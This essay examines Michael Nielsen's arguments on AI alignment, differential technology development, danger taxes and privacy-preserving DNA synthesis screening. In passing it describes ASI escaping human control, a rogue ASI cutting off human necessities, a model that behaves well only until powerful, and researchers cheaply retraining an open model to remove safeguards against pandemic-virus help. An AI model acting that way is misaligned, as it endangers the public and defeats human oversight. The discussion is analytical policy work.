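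The safer airliners were an example of market-supplied safety, which companies have a short-term commercial reason to provide. The ozone treaties were mostly non-market safety. Markets tend to neglect a harm if it takes years to appear, is hard to measure or falls on third parties. Economists often call such harms externalities, meaning costs to people outside a transaction. Nielsen finds the term too narrow, since cigarettes and added sugar mostly harm the people who buy them.

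He also thinks that societies have become better at non-market safety, and that this may show up in economic statistics. Growth slowed around 1970, which Tyler Cowen named the Great Stagnation. The economist Robert Gordon attributes much of the slowdown to the fact that inventions like refrigeration and the internal combustion engine can happen only once. In his notes on DTD, Nielsen conjectures that it is also the start of a "Great Realignment". Leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT and CFCs all reached the market with little resistance, and countries then created agencies and rules that slow new technologies down. If he is right, societies have already shown that they will give up some growth for safety. But his evidence is mostly that the rules and the slowdown arrived at about the same time. He does not test the idea by checking whether innovation slowed most in the most heavily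 regulated industries.

### A wider alignment problem

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 of building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Nielsen applies the word to whole societies, asking how to get a liberal society to the point where it "strongly prioritizes" DTD without giving up its liberal values. He considered writing "absolutely prioritizes", but suspected that such a society would come to value safety above all else and damage itself in the long run.

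This wording has the same problem with sorting technologies. In 2026 Nielsen dropped DTD from the definition and asked how a civilization can supply enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. That is an improvement because it concerns results rather than how technologies are labeled. But as with coceleration, someone still has to judge how much safety is enough.

A society has to solve this problem repeatedly, because each powerful new technology changes how much safety the society needs. Even machines that had wiped out humanity would face it, since they could turn on one another or build machines they could not control. Nielsen uses this point against people who would welcome machines as humanity's successors. According to *The New York Times*, Google co-founder Larry Page once told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the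 best would win. Nielsen replies that the winners would inherit the same problem, probably in a harder form, because the technologies around them would be more powerful.

### The argument about AI

Nielsen does not deny that an ASI could escape human control. He finds the possibility plausible and wants people to prevent it. His objection is to treating control as the main goal. In a postscript from June 2025 Nielsen compares this to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms will help, but a swimmer who trains only for arm strength will eventually swim worse. His argument runs through several essays, and its premises are roughly these:

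1. Deep understanding of nature is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons.
2. ASI would greatly speed up discovery, including the discovery of threats. Defences often depend on institutions, which change more slowly.
3. An obedient ASI still gives its user dangerous power. If it faithfully served a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, it would be doing exactly what its user wanted.
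4. Unaligned systems will follow aligned ones, because other people will build them or strip the safeguards from existing models.
5. Technical alignment makes AI products more attractive to customers and governments. This brings in money and talent, and so hastens the arrival of ASI.

Nielsen concludes that technical alignment cannot make ASI safe by itself, and that much of the work on it brings the danger closer. Premises 1 to 4 are enough to show that technical alignment is insufficient. Only premise 5 suggests that work on it does harm, so a reader can reject that premise and still accept the first conclusion.

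Nielsen says that nobody can settle by logic whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm, because the answer depends on what our universe happens to contain. In Premise 1, he claims only that the good and bad uses of such understanding have so far been thoroughly mixed. For instance, a biologist who learns to stop the immune system from attacking a gene therapy has also learned something about how a virus could evade the immune system.

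Premise 3 would not be a problem for a company that successfully trained its systems to refuse dangerous requests, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4. In 2024 Nielsen observed that many models anyone could download, some of them fairly cheap to train, had far surpassed GPT-3, which was huge and expensive when OpenAI released it in 2020. Know-how also spread easily between companies, because researchers in San Francisco changed jobs often and went to the same parties. Removing safeguards was easier still. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help to people seeking a pandemic virus.

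Nielsen adds that people who want a system that understands the world as deeply as possible have a fixed target, but people who want an aligned system must also agree on what it should refuse to do. Because public opinion about that keeps changing, he calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation".

The evidence supports the premise about proliferation well, but it is less informative about timing. Falling prices make older capabilities cheap, while the newest may stay expensive. If aligned systems kept a lead of several years, their owners could use that time to build defences, and the order in which systems arrived would matter a great deal. Nielsen answers that companies have little commercial reason to use a lead that way.

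### Safe matches and building codes

Nielsen's favourite comparison is with fire. Cities protect themselves with fire-resistant materials, alarms, inspections, building codes and fire brigades, not by inventing a match that can light a stove but cannot burn down a house. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", meaning making the world outside the system safe. When he raises this with alignment researchers, they usually agree that governance matters too. Nielsen thinks this answer understates the task, since "the structure of reality is not legislated", and much of the work would be changing materials, buildings and equipment.

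Safety work is expensive. Nielsen wrote in 2026 that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. In 2025 he had divided this estimate into $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses, so it includes fire damage as well as protection. The total was about 1.9 per cent of GDP, and fires still killed people every year. He regards fire as a prototype of a recipe for ruin, because one person can start a deadly fire at no cost, and he hopes nature contains nothing similar that is a few orders of magnitude worse.

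The comparison shows why safety depends on surroundings, but it understates what technical alignment can do. Unlike a match, an AI system can refuse a request or alert somebody to it. Fire safety also includes work on the things that start fires, such as child-resistant lighters and appliances that switch themselves off when they overheat. The comparison also gives little reassurance about external alignment, because people developed fire defences over thousands of years, and there would be no equivalent of a building code against a dominant recipe for ruin.

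### Replies from alignment researchers

The most direct reply to premise 5 appeared two years before Nielsen's 2025 essay and concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and Nielsen thinks RLHF was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT because it made the system polite. He thinks ChatGPT's success then helped set off a race towards ASI.

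Paul Christiano, who developed the method from the mid-2010s, knew of this criticism. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defended his work on it between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people judging what AI systems do, so researchers had good reason to find out how well that works. He also doubted that holding back would have changed much. His group did the research before it had much commercial value, and he expected that others would have done it once it did. He thought the team behind ChatGPT would probably have arrived at RLHF or something equally good, and that if nobody had adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. He did not defend everything labelled alignment research, and wrote that such research should address real alignment problems.

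Premise 5 depends heavily on the size of this effect, which nobody has measured. The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* include a suggestion that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of investment in AI, and a guess that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. ChatGPT's share would then be 2 to 5 per cent. Part of that share must be due to the underlying model, which was far stronger than those behind earlier chatbots. These figures are guesses, and investment grew a great deal afterwards.

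Nielsen calls Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". Yet he makes a similar point when he advises people against alignment work. He says the world always has plenty of people willing to do what investors want, so one more researcher adds little. But if companies would easily find someone else, that researcher also does little harm by taking the job. This fits badly with his claim that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He could reconcile the two by arguing that the early research did the damage, before companies wanted it. Christiano's reply addresses that case, and if he is right, the early research sped things up only by the time others would have taken to catch up.

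Nielsen is more persuasive about how the market affects the field as a whole. He imagines 10,000 people working sincerely on safety, of whom 1,000 happen to do research that suits the AI companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will hire them from that 1,000, while most of the other 9,000 struggle for time and money. The best-funded safety research is then the research that companies want. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example shows how a whole field could drift without any individual changing their mind.

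Some alignment research may still be non-market safety by Nielsen's own definition. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. That reason is weaker for a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, because customers would not notice the problem. Nielsen grants that technical alignment and market-supplied safety overlap but are not identical, yet his advice mostly treats them as the same. A better rule would be to ask whether customers would pay for a particular piece of research.

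Another objection came from a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, who suggested aligning an ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. People conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and they have warned about mirror life before anyone has made it, so an ASI should be able to foresee such dangers too. This is a good answer to premise 3 but not to premise 4, because a restrained ASI protects nobody from somebody else's unrestrained one unless it also has the power to stop that system.

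Another commenter argued that DTD and similar policies only buy time, whereas a fully aligned ASI could provide a lasting solution. Someone replied that such an ASI would have to dissolve existing human institutions, and predicted that people would instead end up with an ASI loyal to one state or company. One answer was that people could instruct an ASI to preserve those institutions and to intervene only against existential or near-existential risks. An AI safety researcher at Astera likewise told Nielsen that if a single ASI is going to dominate the world, then aligning it is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, which companies will keep funding, though he admitted that the issue is "genuinely very complicated". His argument is weakest in this scenario, because premise 4 no longer applies when there are no rival systems left, and nearly everything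 depends on what the one remaining system does.

Another objection is that a rogue ASI needs no new technology to kill everyone. AI systems could come to run robots and infrastructure much like today's, and then together cut people off from basic necessities. Nielsen calls loss of control a special case of his broader worry and describes ASI as a kind of recipe for ruin. But he defines a recipe for ruin as cheap and simple, and the first ASI will probably be enormously expensive. He admits this, and replies that if people can build an expensive ASI, they will later be able to build a cheap one. His reply doesn't cover the years in between, when a single expensive system could already kill everyone. Bostrom's broader hypothesis does cover this case, since it does not require the technology to be cheap. Making the system controllable is one of the most direct protections against that danger,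 whatever other dangers exist.

### Taxing danger

If markets undersupply some kinds of safety, governments could change the prices. A Pigouvian tax is a charge on harm to others, usually set equal to the cost of that harm. Nielsen proposes exploring an AI danger tax of this kind. He says the right rate for an ASI able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited, which amounts to a ban.

Carbon prices show how hard it would be to set lower rates. According to Nielsen, the US government estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions at roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. He finds the fourfold gap between the two Democratic administrations even more telling than the gap between the parties. Carbon is also an easy case, because people can at least measure how much is emitted.

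AI danger has no such unit. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If a new model raises the probability of that catastrophe by one in a million, the expected damage is $100 million. If the increase is one in a thousand, the expected damage is $100 billion. Nobody can currently say which figure is closer for a given model, and Nielsen stresses that a system may look harmless but contain a great deal of hidden danger. The physics of 1901 to 1932 also looked beneficial. The tax would also fall on harmless users, though he thinks they bear some responsibility because their payments help fund later, more dangerous systems.

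Nielsen suggests starting with narrow danger taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities or misinformation, and learning from them. Some of these harms are easier to count, so taxing them could work. But the safety loop already responds best to these harms, and experience with taxing them would teach us little about how to price a danger that nobody has discovered. A danger tax also does nothing about military projects, which do not depend on customers. Such a tax looks like a sensible way to reduce ordinary harms from AI, but a poor defence against recipes for ruin.

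### Anthropic's delay

Without a tax or a law, non-market safety depends on companies making sacrifices that their competitors may not. In 2024, Nielsen was considering whether he had a duty to join an AI company. His test of whether a company was serious was whether it was making real and sufficient sacrifices for non-market safety at the time, including sometimes giving up growth. He doubted that any leading company would pass. He thought that OpenAI had broken its promise to be open, non-profit and subject to a board that put humanity above profit, and that Anthropic had not kept its word to focus on research over commercial products.

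Anthropic has since taken steps to which the test can be applied. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Nielsen's essays predate these steps, so the judgment that follows is not his.

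The delay meets part of his test. Anthropic is acting now instead of promising to act later, and giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice in a fast race. It is less clear whether the delay produces non-market safety. Customers want secure and well-behaved models, so much of the work may be safety that the market would supply anyway, on a slower schedule. The pause in releases is more likely to count as non-market safety, because filters against misuse mainly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers, although a disaster involving its models would hurt the company too.

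The "sufficient" part of the test is harder to meet. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and other companies don't pause. The estimate comes from a model and covers only the training delay, so it does not measure what better security or better filters might achieve. It does suggest that a company can make a serious sacrifice and still give everyone else very little extra time to prepare.

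## Can a society watch for biological catastrophe without becoming a tyranny?

Voluntary delays like Anthropic's gain little time, and a danger tax would not stop someone who wants to cause a disaster. A more direct approach is to watch for dangerous acts and prevent them. Bostrom took this idea to its extreme, and since 2023 Nielsen has been looking for a version that a free society could accept.

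### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom thinks that deterrence, censorship and control of materials can each help in particular cases, but that none protects a vulnerable world in general. He argues that general protection requires two new powers. States must be able to stop virtually anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act, and some global authority must be able to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Preventing a biological catastrophe could require both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a country that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else.

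The policing has to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. A police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss at least eight. Civilization could survive if each of those eight destroyed a city, but not if each used a weapon that kills everyone.

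Bostrom pictures such policing as a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that guards could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. He estimates that watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

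A society might also have to build its surveillance system before it knew of any threat, because a reliable one takes years to build. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it the next. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and people who knew they were always on record might become timid and conventional. Bostrom doesn't say whether the protection would be worth these dangers.

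Nielsen doubts that a society under mass surveillance would stay free. He cites the East German Stasi and the Soviet KGB, and says that Orwell's *1984* was "a warning, not an instruction manual". He suspects that there are other ways to prevent catastrophe, though he doesn't say which he finds promising. But he doesn't want to dismiss the idea by reflex, and asks whether anyone could design a surveillance system that enhances liberty.

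### What "provably beneficial" means

Nielsen calls this possibility "provably beneficial surveillance". It has to be compatible with liberal values, or strengthen them, and be good enough to prevent catastrophic threats. "Provably" means with very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where they apply, as in cryptography, and strong practical safeguards everywhere else. The whole claim can't be proved as a theorem because it is about the real world. Nielsen adapted the phrase from Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial AI". Russell wanted guarantees about AI systems, but Nielsen expects criminals and armies to build systems without them, so he wants guarantees about how a society watches for danger.

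The idea extends an old tradition that includes search warrants, due process and the separation of powers. Nielsen would add institutions designed to have incentives to check up on one another. He is encouraged that there should be easy improvements to make, since most governments have put little care into this. They usually design surveillance with hardly any outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organizations with different motives.

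He is also struck that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to do individuals little harm. This is weak evidence that a state could conduct surveillance safely, because Apple cannot imprison anyone and a later government could demand what Apple knows. By 2024 he was harsher about commercial surveillance, and described Meta's and Alphabet's as aimed at "control and domination".

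Nielsen calls provably beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort", and says that this part of his 2024 essay was the most unpleasant to write. He believes that long-run safety will probably require more surveillance, but that with existing ideas about governance, the surveillance may be as bad as the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. In 2026 he asked again whether a society could have surveillance that protects humane values by design, without relying on trusted authorities, and answered, "Not with current understanding."

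### Following an order for DNA

Nielsen prefers to learn from systems that already exist, and his main example is the screening of DNA synthesis orders. Suppose a university biologist orders a gene from a synthesis company. The company checks who she is, and software compares the gene's sequence with a database of regulated pathogens. If the sequence is too similar to one of them and she has no permission to work with it, the company refuses the order and reports it to law enforcement. Otherwise the company makes the DNA and posts it to her. It keeps a record of the order and the screening result for at least eight years.

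Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, worked roughly this way when Nielsen described them in 2024. They made about 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and had adopted the standards voluntarily. No rule required them to delete or encrypt their records. A company could therefore learn a great deal about its customers' plans, and so could any hacker or spy who broke in.

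Nielsen describes three ways cryptography could help. SecureDNA, a collaboration that offers a screening system, has built some of them into a prototype.

The first is to screen an encrypted version of the sequence. Roughly speaking, software scrambles the ordered sequence and the entries on the hazard list in the same secret way, so that matching sequences still match and the screening service can compare them without reading the order. The company that makes the DNA still has to see the real sequence, but a central service that screens for many companies would not learn what their customers are working on.

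The second protection covers cases that screening misses. The company keeps an encrypted record that neither it nor the screening service can routinely read. If an unknown pathogen later starts an outbreak, investigators can check whether it matches anything in the records. If it does, an independent authority can release a key, much as a judge issues a search warrant, and the investigators can learn who placed the order.

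The third is to keep the hazard list private, because a list of the most dangerous sequences would help an attacker. Trusted experts could add an entry without anyone else learning what it was.

These protections have drawbacks. The warrant comes after the outbreak, so it can deter only people who fear capture, and the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" do not. Because the list is private, a customer whose order the company refuses cannot tell whether the order matched a pathogen or a harmless sequence that somebody added to hamper a rival. An independent auditor could check the list but would then hold the dangerous information. Nielsen also warns that an adversary can steal keys or demand them at gunpoint.

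### The American rules of 2026

The United States is now making much of this voluntary system compulsory. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by executive order, the White House issued a national policy on screening to replace a weaker framework from 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what will change by October 2027, when the policy comes fully into force.

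If a federal grant pays for the biologist's work, she will have to buy synthetic DNA from a certified supplier. The supplier must verify her identity and screen her order with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. If her laboratory instead buys a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the premises, the machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. If she breaks the rules, she can lose her funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and her violation can count against her whole university.

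*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays several American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but pointed out that it covers only researchers with federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States and only to new machines, although many older ones are in use.

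The gap for private buyers fits Nielsen's account of non-market safety. Companies that screen must compete with companies that save money by not screening, and a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, and two bipartisan bills are before Congress. Until one passes, a future president can revise the policy, and NIST's role depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

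Bostrom's remedy would require a global authority to close the gap abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may instead adopt American standards without any treaty, to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have initiatives of their own. States have also shown some restraint without a world government. In a 2025 podcast interview with Sina, *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen said that the world had done remarkably well at limiting biological and chemical weapons. A biological weapon threatens the side that uses it, which he thought was one reason for this success, but that threat would not restrain a doomsday cult.

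Even supporters of screening do not expect it to be complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the targets that the funder Sentinel Bio has proposed for 2030. More than 80 per cent of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Nielsen's 80 per cent was a share of the DNA, not of the providers. Up to a fifth of providers might still not screen, so the funder also wants enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which ones they are. It also wants legitimate customers to be able to get DNA cheaply and easily.

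The new policy does much more for safety than for privacy. Suppliers must now keep records for at least eight years, as consortium members already did, and none of the requirements the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists would hide a harmless order from screeners. The cryptographic protections, which would do most to make the system provably beneficial in Nielsen's sense, appear to remain optional.

### What the watchers can miss

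Surveillance does little good if the watchers don't understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century general visiting the Manhattan Project in 1945. The general could tell from the scale and secrecy that something important was happening, but he would have no idea why anyone wanted to process so much uranium. This happened in the Second World War, when the German High Command could see Britain's radar stations but did not grasp how much British air defence depended on them.

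Screeners have the same difficulty, since a list of known pathogens cannot include one that nobody has discovered. Border officers have it too. In *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, Atanda (2026) reports that American officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. The problem is worst for recipes for ruin, which may look harmless until somebody understands them.

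Nielsen concludes that screening is a social problem more than a technical one. Its success depends on whether defenders or attackers understand biology better, and on how fast the defenders' safety loop corrects mistakes. He suggests that small, fairly harmless cases of misuse may help by keeping screeners alert, much as a vaccine or a mild infection prepares the immune system. Such cases can help only if somebody notices them and they come before a large one.

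NIST's plan to "red-team" suppliers, which means testing them with simulated attacks, is closer to a vaccine, because it gives screeners practice before any real misuse. Screeners may also get new tools, such as watermarks. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, which Google DeepMind has shown can watermark AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A watermark could help a DNA company trace a design's origin, provided that the designer's software adds one. The rules themselves will change more slowly, since the new policy calls for a minimum of one review every four years.

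Defensive work can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American media and political offices, killing five people. In 2008 the FBI said it believed the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at the US army's biodefence laboratory who had helped with the investigation. Ivins died before a trial, so no court tested the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the government had trained the attacker and given him the anthrax.

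Nielsen says the case at least raises the question of whether biodefence programmes do more harm than good. The case cannot settle that question, because nobody can count the attacks these programmes prevented. It also shows a weakness in the private hazard list, which keeps dangerous information from outsiders but not from the experts who maintain it.

### Immune systems and buildings

Nielsen wants several layers of defence because any screening will sometimes fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats DNA screening as one part of prevention, and has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding and recovering. Defences outside the laboratory matter more if AI makes biological design easier. Nielsen argued in 2026 that the safeguards in biological design models such as the Arc Institute's Evo 2 are too fragile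 to rely on.

One layer would be what the biotechnology entrepreneur Hannu Rajaniemi calls an "immune-computer interface". People would carry a device that senses pathogens around them and adjusts their immune response in time to prevent or weaken an infection. Nielsen says this could end infectious disease, but he stresses that it is speculative and would take many breakthroughs in sensing and immunology.

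The device appeals to Nielsen partly because individuals would do the monitoring for their own benefit. But it could malfunction, and an attacker or a government could use it to harm or control the wearer. He suggests open-source, decentralized designs so that no single company holds that power. His complaint about open-source web browsers applies even more here, since few people could check the software that adjusts their immune system.

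Another layer of defense is to make buildings safer from disease, as cities made them safer from fire. Nielsen, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, notes that laboratory space at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, with both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. He is half joking, and does not propose that everyone live in a laboratory. At that price, a hundred million homes of 1,000 square feet each would cost $100 trillion, about three times what the United States produces in a year. Better air filters, which Bostrom lists among the technologies worth promoting, would give part of the protection for much less money.

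Safer buildings avoid the conflict between safety and liberty better than any of the other defences here. An air filter can trap a pathogen that no screener has heard of, without recording what anyone is doing. It also protects people from natural epidemics, so governments can think it worth buying even if they don't accept the vulnerable world hypothesis. But it would do little against a pathogen that spreads by food, water or touch.

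### Can surveillance stay limited?

When Nielsen describes provably beneficial surveillance, many people reply that pervasive surveillance inevitably leads to totalitarianism. As early as the third century BCE, the Chinese philosopher Han Fei recommended surveillance and heavy punishment to rulers who wanted to keep their thrones.

The privacy writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, makes a more careful version of the objection. He imagines a law that puts a camera in every home and lets the police switch it on only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and they would give a powerful means of control to any later government that acted out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgement.

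Nielsen replies that such objections "tautologically do not apply" to his idea, because surveillance that led to tyranny would not be provably beneficial. This is true, but Sanchez's point is that nobody can know in advance which systems will stay benign, and a definition does not help anyone identify them. "Provably" includes practical safeguards as well as mathematics, so a later government could repeal some of what the guarantee depends on. Nielsen does value the instinctive hostility to surveillance, which he thinks has helped keep surveillance in check, and he admits that his own idea could weaken that hostility.

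Nielsen gives a better answer in his 2026 essay, where he says that societies are already sliding into surveillance crisis by crisis, often with systems designed by the police. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Like Nielsen, he suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve before the system can operate, so the two are closer on this than the freedom tags suggest. These are good reasons to study safer forms of surveillance now, but weaker reasons to build a general system, because a half-finished one would also be available in the next panic.

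DNA screening largely avoids Sanchez's objection because it monitors orders for a product rather than the whole population. Most people never order DNA, and a tyrant who seized every record would learn some commercial and scientific secrets but little about his opponents. But screening depends on the attacker needing something that only specialized companies and machines can make. If a recipe for ruin used ordinary household materials, there would be no such company or machine to monitor, and stopping it would take something much closer to Bostrom's freedom tags.
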